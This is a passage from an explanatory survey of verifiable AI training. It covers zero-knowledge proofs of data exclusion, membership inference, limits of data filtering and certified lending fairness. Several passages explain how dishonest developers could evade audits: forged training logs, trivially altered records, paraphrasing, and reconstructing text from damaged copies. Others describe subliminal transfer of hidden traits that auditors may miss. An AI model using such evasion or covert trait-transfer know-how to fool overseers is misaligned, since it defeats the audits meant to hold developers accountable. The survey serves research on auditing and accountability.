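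In Sharma's example, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor might breach European data protection law, so the bank instead publishes a commitment to them before the training. The company commits to its own training data and proves that it trained a linear or logistic regression on that data. The auditor then checks every training record against the bank's commitment and learns which ones belong to the bank. If none do, the company has proved that it left the bank's data out. For 30,000 training records, the checks would require 600 MB and a little over two minutes.

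Sharma tested the protocol on public data about credit card defaults, mixing the bank's records with others in various proportions. The protocol found all the bank's records and flagged none of the others. But the company commits to its data twice, column by column for the proof of training and row by row for the comparison with the bank's records, and the protocol doesn't check that the two commitments contain the same data. This is a serious gap, because a dishonest company could train on the stolen records and show the auditor rows that leave them out. Sharma calls closing it the highest priority for future work.

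### Near matches

All these methods detect only exact copies, and even a tiny change gives a record a different hash. The lender could therefore add a full stop to the borrower's address, train on the altered record, and still prove that the original is absent.

For loan records, the two sides can prevent this by agreeing on what to compare, for example by hashing only a national identity number in a fixed format, so that changing the address or income doesn't change the hash. The lender could still enter a false number, unless a credit bureau or another outside body signs the records.

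Books, articles and photographs have no identity numbers. For text, the developer can hash every run of, say, 13 consecutive words (an n-gram) and put those hashes in the sorted tree. A 1,000-word article contains 988 such runs, so a proof that none of them is in the tree can be up to 2.5 MB. Common phrases and quotations would produce false matches, so the two sides would have to allow a few matches. A developer could also evade this check by changing every thirteenth word of the article before training, because every run would then contain a changed word.

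Another method, MinHash, looks for texts that overlap heavily. It applies a hash function to all the short runs of words in a text and keeps only the smallest result. If two texts have 80% of their combined runs in common, there is an 80% chance that they share the same smallest result. The developer repeats this with 128 hash functions, sorts the results into 16 groups of eight, and counts two texts as a match if all the results in at least one group agree. The chance of a match is then

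1 − (1 − 0.8^8)^16 ≈ 0.95

For two texts that share only 30% of their runs, the chance is about 0.001. The developer can hash each group into a single leaf, so each text needs only 16 proofs of absence, which total 40 KB.

Most of the computation goes into preparing the tree. The developer has to prove that it calculated the groups correctly for every text in the dataset, which means about 128,000 small calculations for each thousand words. The auditor should choose the hash functions after the developer has committed to the data. Otherwise the developer could reword a text until no group matched. A thorough paraphrase or a translation would still go undetected, because it shares too few words with the original.

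Developers use embeddings to find looser similarities. A neural network converts each item into a list of numbers, called features, and similar items get similar lists. The proof then has to cover running that network on every item in the dataset. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, tried this for the case of a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company trained on her picture. The company proves that the features of each training image differ from those of her picture. The proof cost $108 for 1,020 photographs of flowers, or about ten cents each.

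At that price, a dataset of a billion images would cost over $100 million. The company could probably commit to the features and reuse them for the next copyright holder, so later queries should be much cheaper. But somebody still has to choose the threshold for how different two images must be. The proof shows only that the distance between two lists of numbers computed by the network exceeds that threshold, and a court might still find that one image copies the other.

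### Data that arrives by another route

The copyright check is one use of the ZkAudit system, which can also prove the second statement, that the committed data produced the weights. The company commits to the dataset, takes the order of the records from a public source of random numbers, and proves each step of training. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the weights, written as a function F. If the company agrees, it publishes the answer with a proof that it calculated F on the same data and weights as in training.

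Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small recommender system. Proving a training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and verifying the proof took 10 milliseconds. They estimated that a full proof of training could cost as little as $282 while keeping accuracy within 1% of the ordinary model's. Checking whether the recommender was hiding a film cost $0.42 to $10.59, but an audit that required training the model twice cost $8,456.

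The proof of training can start from random weights or from a public model that someone else has already trained. In their main experiments, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, which is far cheaper than starting from nothing. But if the copyright holder's picture helped to train the public model, it also helped to shape the new one. The certificate would still truthfully show that the picture was absent from the company's dataset. With θ₀ for the public model and D₀ for its training data, the full history is

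θ₀ = Train(D₀, s₀), and θ = Train(θ₀, D, s)

To prove that the picture was left out of training, someone has to prove both training runs and show that the picture is in neither D₀ nor D. This is not yet possible for large language models, because nobody can prove the first run.

A dishonest developer could also create the problem deliberately. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a developer that trains first on data it has privately collected and then on the trust's data. A proof that begins at the second stage would be correct but would not cover the private data. The developer might even claim that the weights from the first stage were random. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the initial weights to be generated from a seed that she helped choose.

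*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes the hash of the public starting model in the statement. Each leaf of its Merkle tree contains a training example with its source, licence and preprocessing. The developer can then prove limits on whole categories of data. In one test, medical examples could make up at most 5% of each pass through the data. A limit of zero would exclude the category, which is often more useful than excluding single records. The limits work only if the labels are right, and someone could label a medical example "general". The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

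*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a language model's answer to an approved dataset without proving the training steps. It uses signed information about the data and a commitment to the model's weights, and it produces a proof in less than a second. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants an answer that comes from the hospital's own records, not from public sources. But the system gives only a statistical guarantee that the approved data helped shape the model. A model trained on the hospital's records and a thousand public websites would also meet that condition, so the proof is evidence that the developer used the approved data, but not that it used nothing else.

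Synthetic data causes a similar problem even when training starts from random weights. The lender might buy records of invented applicants from a data broker, who generated them with a model trained on real borrowers, including the woman who asked the lender to leave her out. Her record isn't in D, and the proof of training is valid, but the lender's weights still depend on her record. The same happens if a model trained on her record labels the training data or selects which examples to keep.

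To rule this out, the broker would also have to provide a certificate for its model, as would anyone whose model helped to train the broker's. If that is too demanding, the broker could instead prove that it trained its model with differential privacy. This would limit how much the woman's record could have influenced the invented records, and therefore the lender's model, but it wouldn't show that her record was absent.

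### Why the weights can't settle the question

The finished model may not show whether certain data was used, because different datasets can produce the same weights. For example, a model might have a single weight w, which it predicts for every record. If the correct value for a record is t, the error is ½(w − t)² and its slope is w − t. A batch with the values 2 and 6 has an average slope of w − 4, and so does a batch with the values 3 and 5. Both batches change w by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer used the record with the value 6.

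A developer could alter a training log to hide that a record was used, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues call forgeability in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They were studying unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a finished model. In their scenario, the developer keeps the model unchanged but replaces each batch in the log that contains the unwanted record with another batch that has nearly the same effect. The developer finds each replacement by drawing many batches at random from the remaining data and keeping the best match. An auditor who reruns the step sees a small difference and attributes it to rounding. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete training log can't formally prove that a record was absent.

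Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to detect than Thudi and colleagues thought. A forged batch has to produce the right average slope for every weight in the model, and a real model may have millions. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest reruns differ for several kinds of network. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than those differences, so an auditor who sets her tolerance carefully would notice them.

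An exact forgery would leave no error. Suliman and colleagues found that, in theory, infinitely many batches may have exactly the same effect. But most of them aren't valid data because they contain, for example, pixels with impossible brightness values. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

Most proofs of training use exact whole-number arithmetic, so an approximate forgery fails. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead accepts each new weight within a set tolerance. This could leave some room for forgery, but the paper reports that the limits on each step defeat attempts to exploit the tolerance.

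Even an exact proof shows only that training on D produces θ. The developer might have obtained θ from another dataset first. If the lender gets the same weights without the borrower's record, the record made no difference to the weights, unless the lender selected D afterwards to imitate the record's effect. To make this harder, the lender should commit to D before training and let public random numbers determine the order of the records, as in ZkAudit. Thudi and colleagues recommend proofs of computation, arguing that a developer can only make a checkable claim about the procedure it followed.

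### Testing the model from outside

If the developer refuses to cooperate, outsiders can only test the model's behaviour. The standard method, membership inference, relies on the tendency of models to predict text from their training data better than other text. If a model predicts an article suspiciously well, the article's publisher may conclude that the developer trained the model on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a model predicting a publisher's article well isn't sound evidence that it was trained on the article. The publisher has to show that a model that never saw the article would be unlikely to predict it so well. To measure that, the publisher would have to train similar models without the article, but it doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training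 anyway.

Comparing the article with other texts doesn't solve the problem. Texts written after the model's training are new to it, but they also mention new people and events, so the test may only be detecting how recent they are. An unpublished draft of the same article is a closer match, but once the article is published, other people quote and discuss it, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

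Publishers who prepare in advance can get sound evidence that a model was trained on their text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the developer never used an article, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the model's ranking of the billion possible numbers. The chance that it ranks in the top 1,000 is therefore at most one in a million. Hidden patterns in the text, called watermarks, work on a similar principle. Publishers can also try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

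These tests can all show that a developer used some data, but a negative result is weak evidence that it didn't. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) presents a watermark test that detects 73.4% of cases when the injection rate of watermarked text is 10%, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. If a publisher thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used its text, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 21%, because the test misses more than a quarter of the models trained on the text.

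False accusations also add up when many people test the same model, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. If 1,000 owners each ran a test with a 1% error rate on a model that wasn't trained on their work, about ten would wrongly conclude that it was. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to control such errors by examining a whole set of texts together and limiting the rate of false identifications. That limit doesn't cover texts the method misses, so an unflagged text may still have been used in training.

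A developer can also disguise its data by paraphrasing it before training, and *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that evidence for a court has to withstand this. It notes that the court that ruled on Anthropic's use of books in 2025 relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. Liu and Sharma say their training log can also show that a developer did not use certain data, but this again requires the developer's cooperation.

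### What disclosure rules ask for

The law in Europe and California requires much less than a proof. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, required developers to disclose, by 1 January 2026, information such as the sources of their data, the number of examples, and whether they include personal information or synthetic data. The European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026).

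The borrower couldn't tell from these summaries whether a developer had used her record, nor could an author tell whether it had used her book. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a gap between what the rules are meant to achieve and what they require. The paper distinguishes descriptions of the data from access to it. The most limited kind of access would let someone submit a document and learn only whether it is in the dataset. Membership and non-membership proofs could make those answers trustworthy without opening the dataset to anyone.

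Enforcement is difficult too. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is especially hard for a regulator, who would have to know which undisclosed data to test for. For a small model, a proof of training from random weights would be enough, because it accounts for everything that went into the training run. For a large language model, the regulator still has to rely on documents, complaints and inspections.

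Shen and colleagues add that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data. A proof about the dataset can't show this either if the developer supplied the consent or licence labels itself. The developer would need signed permissions from the people or publishers concerned, and could then prove that every record in D came with one.

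## Does leaving data out keep the matching behaviour out?

Leaving a subject out of the training data usually makes a model much worse at it. But the model can learn part of the subject from the data that remains, and anyone who can fine-tune the model or write its prompt can supply the rest. Leaving data out does even less to prevent tendencies, such as a bias against one group of borrowers.

Suppose a developer has a perfect exclusion certificate. It has proved that nothing in its training data matches a public rule, and that the weights came only from this data and a random start. An auditor who asks for such a certificate probably hopes that this argument holds:

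the data is absent → the model lacks the knowledge → the model won't show the behaviour

*Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could also serve censors, states that "information absent from pre-training cannot be generated" unless later training or the prompt supplies it.

### A deleted column

The lender's model is the easiest place to see the argument fail. Say the law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's ethnic group, so the lender deletes that column from its records and proves that it is gone. In this made-up example, the records cover 2,000 past applicants from two groups and two postcodes:

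| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group P | 800 | 200 |
| Group Q | 200 | 800 |

In both postcodes, 95% of group P and 85% of group Q repaid their loans. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90%. With the group column, the model would approve everyone in P and nobody in Q. Without it, the model has only the postcode to go on:

North: 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.85 = 0.93

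South: 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.85 = 0.87

It therefore approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which means 80% of group P and 20% of group Q. Deleting the column has reduced the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 60, but the lender's rule allows only five. The postcode has no effect of its own on repayment here and matters only as a proxy for the group.

Deleting the postcode as well may not help much, because other columns can also predict the group. If three columns each predict it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. The lender could delete everything that correlates with the group, but that might include income and payment history, which it needs to predict repayment. It also needs to know who belongs to which group to find the proxies or measure the gap, so it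 has to keep the deleted column for the audit, even though the model never trains on it.

### Passages the model never saw

Language models can recite passages that were absent from their training data, at least by the usual definition of absent. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They collected 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted the collected passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

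The new model could still finish up to 40% of the passages when only exact copies were deleted from its training data, and about 1% when all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with any of the passages was deleted.

Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages that models could still complete after their deletion from the training data, searched the data for similar text, and found near-copies every time. Under the strictest filter, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular sequence. The researchers found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted passage. A certificate that covers near-copies is therefore good evidence that the model can't recite a distinctive text, provided that the developer is honest.

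A dishonest developer can get around such a rule. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, including a social media post, and made 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, and the replaced positions differed between copies. After fine-tuning on copies of the post, even a model with half a billion weights could complete it word for word, although no copy shared a long run of words with the original. Larger models generally did better.

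### Leaving out a whole subject

Leaving data out works best for a broad subject that depends on specialist facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was about 8% of the main training set. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on the rest and compared it with one trained on everything.

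The test questions covered related but harmless knowledge and had four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered one 35.4%. The filtered model therefore still beat chance in this format, even though O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Filtering lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge only slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

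A certificate for this model would state that no training document contained two or more of the listed terms. The training data could still contain some dangerous biology, since the list missed 2% of the documents it was meant to catch in one test set. More than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort the flagged documents more carefully. Adding it would make the rule more precise, but it would be harder to prove that the training data followed the rule.

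Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights by replacing individual medical words and phrases in the training data with a blank marker. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they discarded whole documents, the equivalent was about 30 times less. The model trained with the blanks also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little loss in other subjects. But the method needs an accurate classifier. When they deliberately mislabelled some of the words, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

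Companies already filter their data, but outsiders learn little about how. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes methods hard to compare. An exclusion certificate would help even if it guaranteed nothing about behaviour, because it has to contain the exact rule for what was excluded.

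### What the remaining data teaches

A model may need very little data to learn a skill. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which contained a French phrase or quotation. A perfect certificate would rule out such stray examples, but a model can also learn a skill from data that contains no example of it.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this with chess, where a player whose king is under attack (in check) must deal with the attack at once. They trained small models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, then showed them the first check of 2,000 other games. Among legal replies, the models' top choice matched the move actually played in 65 to 68% of cases, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all games.

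The models with no checks in their training data were worse than the others at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal paired positions so that, of the same two moves, one was legal in the first position and the other in the second. These models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 to 78% of pairs, compared with 93 to 97% for the others. So they had learned from other games what a good reply looks like, but only part of the rule that makes it necessary.

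Something similar happens in biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The improvement was 36% as large as with unfiltered data, and it must have come from proteins of other organisms. Fine-tuning one filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model.

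A model can learn facts, as well as skills, that were left out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact without stating it. In one of five tasks, the data gave the distances from an unnamed city to various known cities. No single distance identifies the city, but after training the model could say that it was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5. A rule excluding every document that names Paris would have left all the distances in the training data.

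To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, a filter would also have to remove hints of it, and nobody knows how to recognise them all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed the filters. Experiments so far suggest that the answer depends on the subject. Models pick up general skills from related data fairly easily, but a model that has never read about a particular laboratory technique has much less information from which to work it out.

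### Putting the knowledge back

An exclusion certificate covers the weights as they were at the end of training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train them further on the excluded data.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it for far longer than safeguards added after training usually last, which is typically a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring back the removed knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the best of these later safeguards. This is an advantage of excluding data, since many companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

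Leaving data out gives modest protection against a determined attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, and restoring the lost performance of their own protein models cost at most $79. Getting the right data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous data would require more expertise. But much of the viral data that Maiwald and colleagues removed is public.

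The more a filtered model has learned about everything else, the less of the missing data it may need to learn what was left out. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights on data from which they had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once they restored the documents, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In chess, they also tried to teach a filtered model a scrambled version of the check rule. A model trained from scratch could learn either version equally easily, but the filtered model needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. This suggests that the filtered model already had much of what it needed for the real rule.

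These results conflict on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their original training data to catch up, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger one. Differences in method may partly explain this, since the two groups used different kinds of models and Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data. The results don't justify assuming that exclusion becomes either safer or weaker as models grow.

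A developer that keeps its weights secret can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning them freely, but it can't stop users from putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use facts that had been excluded from their training data. A model with a search tool could find such an abstract itself. Someone who can find the information doesn't always need the model, but the model can still explain or apply it.

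There may also be better ways to handle dangerous data than leaving it out. *DETER* (2026) explores whether a developer can train on it in a way that makes the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later. If this works, the model could be safer than a filtered one but wouldn't qualify for an exclusion certificate.

### Tendencies

The behaviours discussed so far require knowledge, but rudeness and willingness to help with a crime do not. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering out toxic text has had mixed results, and that models trained on the filtered data are sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because those come from a few documents, while a tendency can emerge from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge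 than for narrower behaviours.

The most extreme evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They prompted one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes took on the teacher's preference, although the numbers contained no reference to it. A model might therefore prefer cats even if its developer truthfully certified that its training data contained no text about them.

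The effect varies a lot. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers with a preference for crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, but students of teachers with a preference for owls named the owl in only 9%. Training on the numbers also changed how the students represented unrelated images. In 53 of 56 students, these internal representations moved closer to the animal, colour or other subject that the teacher was set to like or dislike. This happened even with disliked subjects, which the students rarely named as favourites, so an auditor who only asked a student about its preferences could easily miss the change.

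Abilities can pass through unrelated data too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on such data raised one student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, though no student did as well as its teacher. The teacher doesn't have to write the data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers picked up a hidden trait through another model's scores for them. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite instead, so testing only for the teacher's own trait isn't enough.

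One explanation is that the teacher's preference shifts the numbers inside the model in a particular direction, which leaves a faint statistical trace in everything it writes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when the researchers pushed a teacher in this direction, its students chose cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. When they removed the direction, the transfer stopped. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the transfer to LoRA. If that is right, the risk might be lower for a developer that trains all the weights rather than just LoRA's thin matrices. The first experiments can't settle this, because many of them used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its method.

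*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though it can also happen between different models if the data covers many subjects. Developers who fine-tune a model on text written by an earlier version of it therefore have the most reason for concern.

Leaving data out can even create a tendency. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of truly random numbers, with no teacher. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards or away from naming a certain animal as its favourite, and skipping some of them in training changed the model's answer. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked varied from model to model. But it means that a developer could honestly prove it had left certain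 data out even though leaving that data out caused the behaviour.

### What to ask for

An exclusion certificate is strong evidence that a record was not used, as long as the proof covers all of training and any models that wrote or selected the data. It is only partial evidence that the model lacks the knowledge in that record. The auditor should also ask for an exclusion rule that covers the whole subject, including near-copies, and for test scores on the finished model, and find out whether outsiders can fine-tune the model or connect it to a search tool.

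A certificate that data was left out is weak evidence that the model will not show the matching behaviour. Even if the lender in the example proved that it had deleted the group column, its approval rates would still differ between groups by 60 points. If the auditor cares about the gap, the lender has to measure it on the finished model and prove the result.

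## How can group fairness be certified without showing the model?

A lender can commit to its model, run it on a list of applicants inside a zero-knowledge proof, and show that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than an agreed amount. For a small model this takes seconds or minutes. Deciding which applicants to count and which definition of fairness to use is harder, because a model can look fair on one list, or by one definition, and unfair on another.

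### Gaps and ratios

Group fairness compares outcomes or error rates between groups of people. The simplest version, demographic parity, compares approval rates. If ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an applicant and s is her group, the gap is

|Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = P) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = Q)|

Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group P and 480 of 1,000 in group Q. The gap is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, more than twice what the five-point rule allows.

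An auditor could also divide the rates, which gives 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice uses this ratio. Under federal guidelines adopted in 1978, a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. The lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, so it would just pass, but the rule is a rough guide for hiring and was not written for loans.

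The gap can also be small when the ratio is low. If a lender approves 5% of one group and 2% of the other, the gap is three points, but the ratio is 0.4. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. In the first example, the lender refuses 40% of group P and 52% of group Q, and 40/52 is about 0.77, which is below four-fifths.

Equalised odds takes into account whether people repay. If y = 1 means that an applicant would repay and y = 0 that she would default, it requires

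Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = t, s = P) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = t, s = Q), for t = 0 and t = 1

Both groups must have the same chance of approval among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. A certificate would allow a small difference in each case.

### Definitions that conflict

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in P and 480 of 1,000 in Q would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. It satisfies equalised odds, but the approval rates differ by 0.12. The lender could close the gap by approving 540 people in each group, but it would then refuse 60 people in P who would have repaid and approve 60 in Q who would default.

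In general, if a share b of a group would repay, and the model approves a share u of those who would repay and v of those who would default, the group's approval rate is

u·b + v·(1 − b)

Under equalised odds, u and v are the same in both groups, so the gap is (u − v) times the difference in b. The gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make the model useless.

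A certificate therefore uses one of several disputed definitions of fairness. If the groups repay at different rates and the model predicts repayment better than chance, proving that it satisfies equalised odds exactly also proves that it violates demographic parity.

A lender can also satisfy demographic parity while treating one group's good applicants badly. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves the most creditworthy members of one group and the least creditworthy members of another, at equal rates. Equalised odds would expose this, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it lacks much of the data for that test. Demographic parity needs only the decisions and the group labels, which helps explain why certificates usually use it.

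### Counting inside a proof

The direct method is to run the committed model on every applicant in an audit set and keep four hidden counters: the number of applicants in each group, N_P and N_Q, and the number of approvals, c_P and c_Q. Division is awkward in whole-number arithmetic, so the proof multiplies out the fractions. For a limit θ, the lender has to show that

|c_P·N_Q − c_Q·N_P| ≤ θ·N_P·N_Q

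With the lender's figures, the left side is 120,000. If θ is 0.05, the right side is 50,000, so no valid proof exists. The four-fifths rule becomes 5·c_Q·N_P ≥ 4·c_P·N_Q. Both sides equal 2,400,000, so the lender passes.

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for US bank supervision, applies the direct method to real mortgage applications from 2022. It splits 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proves each batch in under four seconds. The combined gap was within 0.0029 of the true value for the held-out data, about the difference expected from sampling.

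The time depends on the model as well as the number of applicants. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, tested the direct method on 45,222 people from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. It took 5.4 seconds for logistic regression and 40 seconds for a small neural network. The method soon becomes impractical for larger networks, and the result holds only for the people on the list. Other designs therefore use evidence from how the lender trained the model, from the weights, or from the decisions the model makes once it is in use.

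### Training a fair decision tree

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) certifies the training of decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions. It avoids a separate fairness test because the result can depend heavily on which samples the auditor picks.

Ordinary training chooses the questions whose answers reveal the most about repayment. The fair version also measures how much each answer reveals about the applicant's group, as information gain in bits, and rejects any question whose gain exceeds a limit. If the two groups are equally large, the gain ranges from 0 bits for a question that both groups answer alike to 1 bit for a question that separates them completely. In the earlier example of the deleted column, 80% of group P and 20% of group Q lived in the north, so asking for the postcode would give a gain of 0.28 bits.

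The public statement contains the limit, along with commitments to the tree and the training records. The witness is the tree and the records themselves, including each person's group. Checking the limit inside the proof requires following the records through the tree, counting how many people from each group take each branch, and calculating the gain at every question.

According to Shamsabadi and colleagues, a company can certify a decision tree in less than two minutes. They used four datasets, covering criminal reoffending, local crime rates, credit card defaults and income. The method works for demographic parity and equalised odds, and extends to collections of trees.

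However, a limit on information gain that looks strict can still allow a large gap between the groups' approval rates. A question that 60% of group P and 48% of group Q answer with yes has an information gain of only 0.01 bits, but if the lender approved everyone who said yes, the gap would be 12 points. Keeping the gap within five points in a tree with one question would require a limit of about 0.0018 bits. Gains also add up along a path, so four questions at that limit could together reveal 0.0072 bits, enough for a gap of about ten points. An auditor who cares about the five-point rule should therefore ask for the gap itself as well. Both figures would describe the training data, and future applicants may differ from it.

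### A score from the weights

Zhang and colleagues designed FairZK to calculate a fairness score without running the model on anyone. Besides the weights, the calculation needs two statistics for each input, such as income: the difference δ between the two groups' averages, and the largest distance Δ between any person and the average of her group. The public statement consists of these statistics, a commitment to the weights and the score. The witness is the weights. For logistic regression with weights w, the formula is

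score = ¼·|w·δ| + ½·(|w|·Δ)

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the model's weighted sum into a probability. Suppose a model has two inputs, income and debts, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with w = (2, −1), δ = (0.10, −0.04) and Δ = (0.6, 0.5). Then

score = ¼·(0.20 + 0.04) + ½·(1.2 + 0.5) = 0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91

The score of 0.91 is an upper limit on the gap. The difference between the groups' averages contributes only 0.06, and the other 0.85 is a worst-case allowance for people who are far from average. Since no gap can exceed 1, the limit rules out only gaps between 0.91 and 1.

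Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on the Adult dataset, a German credit dataset and a dataset on reoffending. The actual gaps were between 0 and 0.25, but the scores ranged from 1.17 to about 2,022, so none of them limited the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the score to compare models of the same design, since fairer models got lower scores. But the score is imprecise even for that. Two versions of a network for the Adult data scored 57.0 and 54.8, although their gaps were 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

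The formula also limits the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, not the difference between their approval rates. If a model gives everyone in P a 51% chance of repaying and everyone in Q a 49% chance, the averages differ by only 0.02. With a cut-off at 50%, the lender would approve everyone in P and nobody in Q.

FairZK's main achievement is speed. For a neural network, the proof works out limits layer by layer, and each layer requires the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Calculating this norm inside a proof takes too long, so the prover supplies the vectors that the product of the matrix and its transpose only stretches or shrinks, along with the factor for each, and the proof checks them. A dishonest prover could list a small factor twice and leave out the largest one, so the proof also checks that the vectors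 are at right angles to each other, up to a small rounding error. With this method, the work grows with the square of the matrix's width instead of its cube.

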